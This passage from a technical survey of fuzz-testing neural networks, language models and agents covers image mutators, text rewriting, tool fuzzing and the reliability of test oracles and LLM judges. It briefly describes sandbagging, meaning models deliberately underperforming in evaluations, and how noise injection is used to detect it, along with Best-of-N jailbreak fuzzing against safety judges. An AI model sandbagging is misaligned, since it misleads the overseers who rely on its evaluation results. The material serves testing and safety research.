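DeepHunter's rule beat uniform selection by only 3 percent, so most of its advantage came from not favouring recent images. TensorFuzz's formula almost always picks one of the last few images added, so a fuzzer that starts with 500 images would probably neglect most of them. Odena and Goodfellow had found the same formula faster than uniform selection, but they mutated images with noise and judged novelty by distance. Here all the rules ran inside DeepHunter, with its edits and with neuron coverage as the guide, so the table compares rules for picking images, not whole tools. The totals are counts of errors,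 about four per starting image under the best rule, and many of these may stem from the same weakness.

In an abstract for the conference programme, Xie and colleagues claim that DeepHunter found "4x more defects than TensorFuzz" in compressed versions of MobileNet, an image classifier. In the published abstract, they still describe the tool as useful for finding defects caused by compression but omit the number.

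Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, extended this approach from classification to person detection. They tested YOLOv3, which draws a box around each person in a crowded scene. Its output has no single label to compare, so they counted an altered image as a failure when the network's accuracy on it fell below a set fraction of its accuracy on the original. Some edits also change the correct answer predictably, such as mirroring a photograph, which moves everyone to the other side and requires moving the annotations to match.

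They adapted DeepHunter's check on whether an altered image was still acceptable. If an image failed the check, they tried again, and they discarded it if further attempts also failed. In a second stage, they mutated the images that had already caused failures, assuming these were more likely to reveal other failures. They found several thousand failures, but requiring an increase in neuron coverage did not improve robustness when they retrained the network on the results.

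### Altered images and their labels

All of these tools can report false failures. Suppose a mutator closes the gap at the top of a handwritten 4 until anyone would read it as a 9. A classifier that labels it 9 is right, but a fuzzer that still uses 4 as the correct label records an error. If the mutator instead makes the digit unreadable, no label is correct, so any error the fuzzer records is also false.

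Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, separate these two cases. They call an input valid if someone who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. The smudge is invalid, while the 9 is valid but has lost its original label. An input can also be valid without being realistic. An image of a dog in strange colours may look nothing like a real photograph and still be recognisable as a dog.

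Only a tiny fraction of possible pixel combinations are recognisable pictures of anything the classifier is meant to handle. A mutator can easily produce images outside that fraction, and the network will not flag them, because an animal classifier outputs an animal label even for a picture of a car.

The mutator's design affects how easily this happens. Riccio and Tonella compared five tools that use three different approaches:

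- DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Small changes usually stay close to the original picture, but they can't reach valid images that look very different. They also resemble deliberate attacks more than anything a camera would normally produce.
- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in a dataset. Sinvad, for instance, represents an image as a short list of numbers, changes one of them at random and has the model draw the result. This can produce realistic pictures far from the original, as long as the generative model is good.
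- DeepJanus converts a digit into a set of curves, moves the points that control them and turns the result back into pixels. A change to the curves looks like a change in handwriting, but the method needs a similar description for every new kind of image, and often there isn't a good one.

The study involved 220 people from a crowdsourcing platform, two automatic validators and three classification tasks. Both validators use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on digits reconstructs ordinary digits well and unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image is invalid. The validators differ in how they set the cut-off for this error. DAIV uses the value that best separates normal images from deliberately unsuitable ones, such as cars for an animal classifier. SelfOracle needs only normal images,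 and the tester chooses what share of them it may wrongly reject, for example 1 percent.

Automatic validators judged 84 percent of the generated images valid, but they matched human judgement with 78 percent accuracy. If both percentages described the same set of images, the share that people considered valid could be anywhere from 62 to 94 percent. The validators had trouble with complex images and with simple ones that people could recognise but that looked unlike the training data.

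Even valid images didn't always keep their original labels, although all five tools assume that they do. The raw number of failures is therefore not a reliable count of the classifier's mistakes. Having people label a random sample of the failures would give an estimate of how many are real. Xie and colleagues report that up to 98 percent of DeepHunter's altered images were valid, which suggests that restricted edits help, but that figure is the best case and covers all altered images, not just those that caused failures. Images whose correct label has changed probably make up a larger share of the failures than of all altered images, because a 4 that has really become a 9 is much more likely to make the classifier answer "9" than one that is still a clear 4.

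### BayesWarp and the move away from coverage

Newer tools are designed to find more failures while changing less of the image. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) presents one such tool, BayesWarp. It first makes a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel contributed to the network's decision. It keeps the top 10 percent of pixels, draws boxes around the larger clusters and merges boxes that are close together. It then changes the image only inside these boxes, which can cover at most 60 percent of it.

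BayesWarp also reduces the number of values it has to search by laying a coarse grid over the boxes and choosing one change in brightness for each cell, with smooth transitions between cells. The grid is four by four for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For MNIST it is a single cell, so apart from occasional random noise, the tool only makes the important part of the digit lighter or darker.

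The search tries to move the network from its original class to a chosen target class. If O is the network's confidence in the original class and T its confidence in the target, BayesWarp maximises

f = λT − (1 − λ)O, with λ = T / (T + O).

The search maximises T − O, the difference between the two confidences, because substituting λ into the formula gives (T² − O²)/(T + O), which equals T − O. The adaptive weight λ therefore has no effect on the objective, although Duan and colleagues describe it as first emphasising lowering O and later raising T.

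BayesWarp chooses what to try next by fitting a statistical model to the results so far, which gives a predicted value of f and an uncertainty for any proposed change. The tool draws 32 random candidates and picks the one with the highest sum of prediction and uncertainty, so it tries both changes that look promising and changes whose effects are uncertain. It starts with the class that the network ranks as most likely after the original. It keeps searching after it finds a failure, and moves to another class only once it has used up the mutations allotted to the current one.

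Duan and colleagues tested six networks, with 100 starting images per dataset and 10,000 mutations per image. They repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the mean number of failures, rounded to the nearest ten, for the best-performing version of the saliency map on the smaller networks. The last two columns show the results with one part of the tool removed.

| Dataset and network | Best older tool | BayesWarp | Changes anywhere in the image | Changes chosen at random |
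|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 1,820 | 3,190 | 1,930 | 160 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1,650 | 3,830 | 2,090 | 190 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 4,120 | 4,750 | 2,580 | 240 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 4,090 | 5,260 | 3,110 | 260 |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 4,630 | 5,750 | 2,690 | 290 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 4,390 | 5,600 | 2,910 | 280 |

BayesWarp found more failures than the older tools on every network, though the gap was much smaller on photographs than on digits. It changed the network's answer for all 100 starting images from CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) and from ImageNet, but for fewer than half of those from MNIST (handwritten digits). The comparison isn't entirely even, because some of the older tools depend on settings for particular networks, and Duan and colleagues ran those only on the combinations in the original papers. BayesWarp also activated a smaller share of neurons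 than the tools designed to increase coverage, so higher neuron coverage did not mean more failures on these networks.

The last column is harder to accept. For all six networks, the count with random changes is exactly 5.0 percent of BayesWarp's count, to the last printed decimal. On LeNet-4, for instance, the counts are 159.5 and 3,190.4, and on ResNet50 they are 280.2 and 5,604.2. Separate measurements on six different networks would hardly ever give the same ratio this exactly. The column shouldn't count as evidence for the guided search until someone has repeated the experiment, which should be possible because the code is public.

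BayesWarp doesn't solve the labelling problem either. It counts a failure whenever the network's answer changes, and Duan and colleagues acknowledge that this measures whether a decision is stable, not whether it is correct. As a partial check, they compared each failure with its original using CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers. A score of 1 means that the two representations point in the same direction. Of BayesWarp's failures, 71.3 percent scored at least 0.8 and 7.3 percent scored below 0.6. For the best older tool, 57.7 percent scored at least 0.8, so BayesWarp's images seem to stay closer to the originals. But a high score doesn't show that an image kept its label, because a 4 and a 9 can look very similar overall and BayesWarp is designed to change the part of the image that matters most to the decision. Human raters would have to judge how many of the images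 kept their labels.

The same methods of altering pictures also work on vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in words. A tester can change either input or move content from one to the other, as PyRIT does when it puts a prompt's text into an image. As with other language models, a changed answer may only be the same answer in different words. Whether an edit preserves the right answer also depends on the question. Darkening a street photograph shouldn't affect the answer to "How many cars are there?", but it may well change the answer to "Is it day or night?" A mutator for these models therefore has to check each edit against both the question and the picture.

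## Generating failure inputs for language models and agents

A small enough change to a photograph usually leaves it looking the same, so an image fuzzer can keep most labels correct by limiting the size of its edits. This doesn't work for text. Suppose a shop gives refunds for 30 days after purchase, and a customer asks its chatbot, "Can I get a refund on a kettle I bought 20 days ago?" The right answer is yes, but changing one character, to make "20" into "40", makes it no. Rewording the original question as "Would you give me my money back for the kettle I purchased 20 days ago?" changes much more of the text, and the answer is still yes.

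Text also can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can, since no word is a tenth of the way from "refund" to "exchange". DeepXplore uses a gradient to adjust pixels, but with text a gradient can point to a mixture of words that nobody could write. Text mutators usually choose from a set of possible edits and try them instead. These edits range from swapping two letters to having another language model rewrite the whole question. The larger the edit, the harder it is to be sure that the right answer hasn't changed.

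### Character edits

The simplest mutator adds typos, as in "Can I get a refnud on a kettel I bought 20 days ago?" The correct answer is still yes, and real customers type like this, so a wrong answer is a real failure. A typo can change the model's input more than it seems to, because a tokenizer that turns "refund" into one token may split "refnud" into several.

The mutator should leave digits alone and reject any edit that turns one real word into another. For example, changing one letter turns "I can now return it" into "I can not return it". Looking up each altered word in a dictionary catches most of these edits. But character edits test little beyond tolerance of typos, since the question keeps its structure and nearly all its wording.

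### Rewrites that keep the meaning

A mutator can also replace words with synonyms or rearrange the sentence, as in "I bought a kettle 20 days ago. Can I get my money back?" But a word that is usually a synonym can change the question's meaning. A thesaurus might offer "credit" for "refund", but if the shop gives store credit for 60 days and has stopped giving refunds by day 40, the swap changes the correct answer for a customer who asks on day 40.

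Computer code is easier to rewrite without changing its meaning, because the rules of the programming language determine what each edit does. In *CoCoFuzzing*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2021) tested three neural networks that read a method (a short unit of a Java program) and describe it in a sentence or guess its name. They wrote ten edits that leave the method's behaviour unchanged, apart from possible rounding. Some add an unused variable or a branch that can never run, others add a number and subtract it again, and one renames a variable. The correct description or name stays the same, so nobody has to label the new examples.

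The fuzzer tries all ten edits on a method and keeps the version that activates the most previously inactive neurons. It then repeats the process on that version, for up to three edits in total. Wei and colleagues chose this limit because three edits kept the inserted code below 30 percent of the program, close to the proportion of such clutter that earlier research found in real projects. They compared the fuzzer with a mutator that made three random edits, starting from the same 1,000 methods for each network. The scores below measure how closely the network's output matched the reference text, out of 100, so a lower score means the tests degraded the output more.

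| Network | Original code | Random edits | Coverage-guided edits | Most damaging single edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralCodeSum | 40.8 | 8.6 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| CODE2SEQ | 71.2 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 58.7 |
| CODE2VEC | 47.7 | 42.9 | 34.5 | 41.0 |

The guided edits did more damage than the random ones on all three networks, but the comparison favours them because the guided fuzzer runs the network on up to 30 candidates for each method to obtain three tests, while the random mutator makes only three. On NeuralCodeSum, inserting a single "if" branch that never runs did slightly more damage than the guided search, so a tester who knew to use that edit could have skipped the coverage measurements for that network. Wei and colleagues attribute NeuralCodeSum's fragility to the way it reads code as a flat sequence of tokens, whereas the other two networks also use the code's grammatical structure. All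 three are much smaller and older than current coding models, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing the search methods.

Ordinary language lacks such exact rules, but a tester can still specify how the outputs for an input and its altered version should be related. This is called a metamorphic relation. For the kettle question, the relation might be that rewording the question must not change the answer. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) tested 36 relations across question answering and three other language tasks, using between 2,165 and 24,217 groups of original and altered inputs for each relation. On average, the outputs violated the relation in 18 percent of groups. Eight of the relations that applied to all four tasks had failure rates from 11 to 23 percent.

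This method can reveal factual errors without an answer key. If a chatbot gives the refund period as 30 days and, when the customer rephrases the question, as 14 days, at least one answer is wrong. The comparison doesn't show which one, and it misses any mistake the model makes consistently. A violation rate of 18 percent doesn't mean that 18 percent of the answers are factually wrong. Some answers would differ even if the tester sent the same words twice, so repeating the unaltered question gives a useful baseline.

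### Templates and grammars

A template is a sentence with gaps to fill, such as "Can I get a refund on a [item] I bought [time] ago?" With five items and six lengths of time, it produces 30 questions. A grammar also varies the wording around the gaps. If it allows four ways of asking for a refund, the same items and times produce 120 questions.

The program fills in each gap itself, so it can work out the correct answer from the shop's policy, such as yes for 20 days and no for 40. Templates can therefore test changes that *should* alter the answer, which exposes a chatbot that says yes to every refund request. Such a chatbot would pass any test that only checks whether rewording changes its answer.

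The filled-in values still need checking, since a gift card may have different refund rules from a kettle. The questions also sound alike, because the mutator can only combine wordings that someone has supplied. It would never produce a question in which the customer explains the problem for three sentences before mentioning the refund.

### Rewriting with a second language model

A second language model can write that customer's message: "The kettle I picked up from you 20 days ago is too big for our kitchen. Could I have my money back?" Messages written this way are more natural and varied than filled templates. But the model may also add a detail that could make the original answer wrong, such as that the customer has already used the kettle.

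QATest, an earlier fuzzer for question-answering systems, mutates the meaning-bearing parts of a question at several levels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EMBERS* that general mutations like these don't target the places where research agents tend to fail. A deep-research agent splits a hard question into smaller ones, searches the web and combines what it finds. Li and colleagues read 384 failed runs from three such agents and looked in each for the earliest mistake that the agent never corrected. In 65.6 percent of the runs, the agent made this mistake while splitting up the question, in 24.2 percent during the search and in 10.2 percent in the final reasoning.

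They derived nine rewriting rules from these failures. One rule replaces a name with an indirect description, so the kettle might become "the appliance I boil water in". Another surrounds the question with true but irrelevant details, and a third adds a small calculation without changing the answer. The rules for the search stage alter the agent's search terms partway through a run, for example by making them more conversational, and the agent continues from there.

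The rewriting model first separates the details it may change from those that determine the answer. In the kettle question, it could replace "kettle" but would have to keep the 20 days and the request for a refund. It then plans the change, checks any new facts on the web, writes the new version and inspects it.

Li and colleagues started EMBERS only from questions that an agent had answered correctly in all three attempts. They ran it for 24 hours on each of 16 combinations of agent software, model and question set. It recorded 8,340 failures, 7.87 times as many as RobustAlpacaEval, which paraphrases questions, and 3.21 times as many as DR-Arena, which builds new research questions from live web pages.

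Much of this advantage came from running more tests. EMBERS ran 3.11 times as many as DR-Arena in the same time, and almost the same share of each tool's tests failed. EMBERS's failure rate was about 1.8 times that of paraphrasing. Human raters judged that 93 percent of a sample of EMBERS's inputs kept the original intent, compared with 28 percent for DR-Arena, so many of DR-Arena's recorded failures may be correct answers to a different question.

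EMBERS's count also includes some false failures. The raters found that 11 percent of its sampled inputs had lost information needed for the original answer. In one case, the rewriting model replaced the year and scores in a question about the Eurovision Song Contest with vague descriptions, so the question no longer identified particular countries. These losses occurred under the two rules that obscure a name or the context, which also had the highest failure rates, 55 and 66 percent, compared with 21 percent for adding irrelevant words to a search. Some of that difference probably comes from questions that no longer had a single right answer.

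Chance also produces false failures, because Li and colleagues ran each altered question only once. An agent that answers a question correctly 80 percent of the time has a 51 percent chance of passing all three initial runs, and then a 20 percent chance of failing the next run even if the question is unchanged. Rerunning the original questions alongside the altered ones would show how many failures the rewriting caused.

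### Choosing which seed to mutate

A fuzzer with thousands of questions in its seed corpus must choose which to mutate next. If it keeps returning to those that have led to failures, it will neglect others that might be better. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Here each seed is a machine, and each play is one mutation and one run of the target. The reward is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

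A standard solution is the upper-confidence-bound rule, which gives seed i the score

UCBᵢ = fᵢ/nᵢ + √(2 ln N / nᵢ),

where nᵢ is the number of runs that used the seed, fᵢ is the number of those runs that failed, and N is the total number of runs across all seeds. The first term is the seed's failure rate so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the fuzzer uses the seed more. The fuzzer tries every seed once, then always picks the one with the highest score.

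Suppose a fuzzer has made 100 runs from three seeds: the kettle question, one about returning a gift and one about returning a sale item.

| Seed | Runs | Failures | Failure rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 60 | 18 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Gift | 30 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Sale item | 10 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The fuzzer picks the sale item question next. That question has never led to a failure, but ten runs are too few to rule it out. If its next ten mutations also pass, its score falls to 0.686 and the fuzzer switches to the kettle question, now at 0.696.

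If every failure counts as a reward, the fuzzer can stay on one weakness, since fifty rewordings of an input may fail for the same reason. A tester can avoid this by rewarding only failures that look new. The bonus is also large compared with the failure rates in this example, so the rule uses many runs for exploration. If the model is slow, a tester may want to reduce exploration by multiplying the bonus by a number below 1.

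EMBERS uses a simpler rule that ignores past failures. Each seed has the weight

w = exp(−α(g + s/2)), with α = ln(20)/10 ≈ 0.30,

where g is the number of successive rewrites since the original question and s is the number of times the fuzzer has already used the seed. The fuzzer then draws a seed at random in proportion to these weights. The rule favours fresh questions and avoids long chains of rewrites, in which the meaning is more likely to drift. Applied to the three refund questions, it would pick the sale item about 95 percent of the time and the kettle question, the source of most of the failures, about once in 1,900 draws.

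Li and colleagues tested a version of EMBERS without this weighting and without a second feature, which keeps a passing question for further rewriting only if the agent took more steps on it than on earlier questions made from the same original with the same rule. This version found 4.6 percent fewer failures across four settings, a difference that chance could explain. DeepHunter's rule for images likewise barely beat uniform selection. The two experiments didn't test the upper-confidence-bound rule, but they suggest that elaborate seed selection may add little to a method that already selects from a wide range of seeds.

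Choosing where to make the edit seemed to matter more. EMBERS first decides, with equal odds, whether to alter the user's question or one of the agent's searches, and then picks a rule. When Li and colleagues replaced this with a random choice of rule, failures fell by 53 percent with one agent and 8 percent with the other. The larger drop is hard to explain from the description alone, because five of the nine rules alter the user's question, so a uniform choice among rules would only raise the share of edits made to the question from 50 to 56 percent.

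### Fuzzing an agent's tools

An agent can also fail because it misuses a tool. For example, the shop's refund tool might accept only eight-digit order numbers without punctuation, while its documentation describes the input only as "order number". A customer who quotes order 1234-5678 may then get an error message instead of a refund. The language model followed the documentation, so the fault lies in the documentation or the tool.

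Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025), in *ToolFuzz*, describe a fuzzer that looks for such faults. They first ran AFL on an agent tool for several hours, and it didn't find a single input that resembled realistic use. ToolFuzz starts from the tool and works back to the user:

1. Analyse the tool's code for the formats it expects, and generate inputs in those formats.
2. Run the tool by itself and collect the inputs that cause errors.
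3. Give the agent's language model the documentation and ask it to call the tool with each of these inputs. Discard any input that it refuses to use.
4. Have a language model write a user's request that contains the input.
5. Give the request to the agent and record a failure if the tool produces an error.

One map-search tool rejects queries of 100 characters or more. ToolFuzz found a long string of addresses that made the tool fail, then turned the string into a request to locate all the addresses.

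Milev and colleagues tested 32 publicly available tools and 35 they wrote themselves. They compared ToolFuzz with two simpler methods in which GPT-4o wrote the test requests directly.

| Method | Requests tested | Requests causing a tool error | Distinct errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the documentation | 28,824 | 11,326 | 38 |
| GPT-4o with the documentation and source code | 20,440 | 6,939 | 42 |
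| ToolFuzz | 3,297 | 999 | 41 |

ToolFuzz found about as many distinct errors as the other two methods, with roughly a sixth to a ninth of the requests. This comparison probably exaggerates its efficiency, because new errors usually become rarer as a run continues, and the other two methods may have found most of theirs early. Comparing the distinct errors each method found in its first 3,297 requests would be fairer.

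Tools can also return a wrong answer without an error. To find these cases, ToolFuzz fills templates with synonyms and looks for inconsistent results. For example, a map tool returned no results for "grocery store near San Jose" but ten for "supermarket near San Jose, USA". ToolFuzz reports a failure only if the agent calls the tool with different inputs, the tool returns different outputs, and a language model rates the agent's answer as implausible.

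Milev and colleagues manually confirmed 622 of the 1,156 requests that ToolFuzz flagged as failures. The other 534, or 46 percent, were false alarms. The simpler methods did much worse, with 11 confirmed failures out of 124 flagged requests and 15 out of 178. The paper's headline claim that ToolFuzz finds 20 times as many erroneous inputs applies only to wrong answers, where the ratio from these counts is even larger. For tool errors, the simpler methods found more failing requests. The 622 confirmed failures come from sets of synonymous requests, so several may reveal the same fault.

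Some of these faults are easy to fix. When a user asked for cancer papers from 2020, a tool that searches PubMed, a database of medical research, returned one from 2024. The agent had put "2020" among the search words because the documentation didn't explain how to search by date. Once Milev and colleagues added the syntax to the documentation, the agent used it and found a paper from 2020. Their agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are now several generations old. Newer models may recover from more tool errors, but they still can't use a feature without information about it.

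Later work covers larger parts of an agent. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) tests sequences of tools, where a fault may appear only when one tool uses another's output. It writes a request meant to lead the agent through the sequence, records where the agent departs from it, and revises the request until the agent completes the sequence or the budget runs out. *No Attack Required* (2026) fuzzes agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs, to find behaviour that violates their specifications.

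Developers and outside testers also use fuzzers to check whether models refuse harmful requests. The loop is the same, but a failure is an answer that the model should have withheld, and a test counts only if the altered request keeps its harmful purpose. Deciding whether an answer is harmful is often harder than detecting a tool error.

### Noise inside the model

In alignment research, "fuzzing" can also mean adding random noise to a model's weights or activations rather than changing its input. Researchers hope the noise will disrupt whatever makes the model hide an ability before it destroys the ability itself. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. They tried about 100 strengths of noise and divided each model's best score by its score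 without noise. The ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models under normal conditions, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models instructed, trained or given an incentive to underperform. Other tests have been less encouraging. *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* describes its own and earlier results as "lukewarm", with only a small improvement on a password-locked model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), noise sometimes raised scores, but testers couldn't use it to distinguish sandbagging from cases where they had failed to bring out a model's full ability. Models may also be able to notice the noise. *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* found that some can tell the random noise typical of such tests from dropout, a disturbance often used in training.

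## Deciding whether an output is a failure

A fuzzer can easily reword a refund question a thousand ways, but testers then need a way to tell which of the thousand answers are wrong. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, illustrates the difficulty with a function that should return true for leap years. The function returns false for 1900, and confirming that this is correct requires knowing that a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. For most inputs to a trained model, nobody has written down the right answer or a rule that produces it, a difficulty software testers call the oracle problem.

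Partial oracles recognise some failures without knowing the right answer. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names differential and metamorphic testing as the most influential. The August 2026 survey of 125 studies that fuzz AI systems sorts their oracles into four groups:

| Oracle | Studies |
|---|---|
| Specification-based (rules, constraints, metamorphic relations) | 44 |
| Differential | 35 |
| Crash or exception | 26 |
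| Inconsistency (for example, a prediction that changes unexpectedly) | 25 |

Some studies use more than one kind, and the kinds are not sharply separated. DeepHunter checks that an edited image keeps its class, which is a metamorphic relation, but the survey lists it under inconsistency. The survey has no separate group for language-model judges, although they now evaluate much of the output in tests of other language models.

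### Crashes and written rules

Crashes and non-finite values, such as the "not a number" (NaN) values that TensorFuzz searched for, are the easiest failures to recognise. False alarms are rare and mostly come from the harness, for example when it gives the program too little memory. But checking only for these failures misses every wrong answer that the program returns as normal output.

A written rule can catch some failures. For example, a shop's customer-service agent must never refund the same order twice. The test harness records every tool call, so a few lines of code can look for a second successful refund with the same order number. This check takes almost no compute and always gives the same result on the same record. It misses failures that nobody thought to forbid, such as sending the refund to the wrong customer.

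Rules about wording are less reliable than rules about actions. If a tester forbids the word "guaranteed" to stop the agent from promising refunds, the rule will wrongly flag "A refund isn't guaranteed" and miss "You'll definitely get your money back."

### Differential tests

A differential test needs a second system that should give the same answer. It works best on two versions of one program, such as a classifier and its compressed copy. The tester still has to choose a tolerance that ignores harmless rounding differences without missing real faults.

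Two language models rarely produce the same text, so their answers have to be compared by meaning. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered each request. For each of the two values, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it) and matched every model's answer to a point on the scale. They measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the twelve scores on each scale and taking the larger of the two. More than 70,000 requests produced strong disagreement.

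Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models indicated failures by checking five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for them. At least one model failed on 23.9 percent of a random sample of 1,000 requests, and on 82.1 percent of requests where the five disagreed strongly. Disagreement was therefore useful for finding failures, but on the other 17.9 percent of those requests all five models passed, so their differing answers were not failures under those rules. All five failed on 1.1 percent of the random sample, and a differential test would miss any of these cases where they failed in the same way.

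Three language models, not people, judged whether answers complied. An answer also counted as failing if the models found its compliance ambiguous.

### Metamorphic relations

In formal terms, if f is the system, x₁ the original input and x₂ the altered one, a metamorphic relation has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

Whenever the input relation Rᵢ holds, the output relation Rₒ should hold too. For example, Rᵢ might be "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and Rₒ "the two answers are the same". *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* describes a test that asked GPT-4 whether one sentence followed from another. GPT-4 answered "neutral" for the original pair but "entailment" (the second sentence does follow) for a paraphrase, which violates the relation.

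The same study collected 191 relations from 44 papers, and some require the output to change in a particular way. For example, adding a negation to a statement should change a fact-checker's verdict, and adding emphatic adverbs to a review should make its measured sentiment stronger.

False alarms occur when the altered input doesn't satisfy Rᵢ, as when a supposed synonym changes a question's meaning. The researchers read more than 900 violations by hand and found that only about 60 percent were real faults. If those violations were typical, the average violation rate of 18 percent mentioned earlier means that roughly 11 percent of the tests exposed a real fault. They also found that labelled answers exposed more faults than the relations did, although the relations exposed some that the labels didn't.

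### Classifiers, language-model judges and people

A classifier learns from labelled examples to sort outputs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It is usually fast enough to check every output from a fuzzing run, and it can recognise a familiar kind of failure even when the wording is new. It may miss kinds of failure that were absent from its training data, and it may flag harmless text that resembles a failure, such as a news report about a crime.

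A language-model judge is more flexible. The tester writes the standard into a prompt, and the judge applies it to each output. It can flag "You'll definitely get your money back" as a promise, which the rule about "guaranteed" would miss. But the judge may apply the standard incorrectly, or its verdict may depend on the output's style. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges that assess harmful answers, cites earlier research in which an apologetic opening alone shifted judges' preferences by up to 98 percent.

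Agreement between judges depends on what they are asked to decide. On 100 questions from a difficult exam benchmark, *PoTRE* (2026) found that two alternative judges gave the same verdict as the first on 98 and 97 percent of the questions. Zhang and colleagues' three judges had to apply a long rulebook to open-ended answers, and each pair agreed on only about 70 percent. Some of that agreement is due to chance, which a statistic called kappa corrects for. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The three judges scored 0.42. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), judges reached 0.81 when distinguishing two ways of resisting an instruction, but only 0.41 when distinguishing three ways of complying. A tester can therefore get more consistent verdicts by asking the judge for a coarser distinction.

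Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so testing a judge's accuracy requires human labels. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of agents, compared its judge with human labels on 140 logs. The judge's average F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of failures caught, was 89 percent. By attack type, scores ranged from 75 percent for agents that contradict each other to 100 percent for two kinds of injected instruction, though each of the six types had only about 23 logs on average.

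Human raters are the usual standard for checking other oracles, and they can catch a failure that nobody anticipated. But they get tired, overlook details and disagree with each other. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a system has a single true oracle, because one engineer's or user's verdict may differ from another's. Human rating is also slow, since one person spending a minute on each output would need about 40 working weeks to read 100,000 outputs.

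### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a fuzzer collects 100,000 outputs, of which 0.1 percent are real failures. Suppose also that a judge catches 95 percent of the failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good outputs.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged outputs, or about 9 percent, are real failures, even though the judge classifies 99 percent of all outputs correctly. Overall accuracy is not very informative here, because a judge that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

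The false alarms outnumber the real failures because there are 999 good outputs for every bad one. If 10 percent of outputs were failures, the same judge would flag 9,500 real failures and 900 good outputs, so 91 percent of its flags would be correct. A judge that performs well on a test set with many failures can therefore raise mostly false alarms on a system that rarely fails. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1 percent to below 0.1 percent for half of the flags to be correct.

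### How a fuzzer collects the judge's mistakes

In practice, unlike in the worked example, a fuzzer's outputs depend on the judge, because the fuzzer keeps the inputs that the judge flags and makes more like them. If the judge mistakes a fictional story for real instructions, the fuzzer will save the prompt that produced the story, and many variations of that prompt will trigger the same mistake. The seed-selection rules described earlier can make this worse, because a seed that reliably produces false alarms looks very productive.

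Repeated attempts have a similar effect even without feedback. If a model never fails on a prompt but the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of its answers, 300 independent attempts will probably produce at least one flag, just as they would if the model really failed 1 percent of the time. With enough attempts per prompt, a tester who counts a prompt as successful after one flag will count almost every prompt.

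*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured this problem on 100 harmful requests, four open models and five methods of attack. One of these methods, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. Another uses a judge's scores directly to guide its search. A first judge, StrongREJECT, selected the answers that it considered harmful, and people then labelled 6,642 of them. They considered 1,437 harmful, or about 22 percent. (The paper attaches 78 percent to this count and 22 percent to the 5,205 harmless answers, evidently the wrong way round.)

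The researchers then gave a balanced subset of 2,746 answers to four other safety judges. The judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. One was right 59 percent of the time and another 51 percent. Moving the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" couldn't fix this. On answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful answer above a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Human ratings of harm also didn't rise consistently as the attacks progressed, so searching longer didn't reliably produce more harmful answers.

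People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that judges find easy. These results therefore don't mean that judges are no better than chance on ordinary outputs. The sample also left out the harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed, so it can't be used to estimate how many there were. But a fuzzer saves flagged answers, so this test is relevant to anyone deciding whether to trust a saved collection.

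The figures also depend on the standard the human raters used. They counted an answer as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if the instructions wouldn't work. Also requiring workable instructions could only have lowered the 22 percent.

### Second judges, human audits and corrected rates

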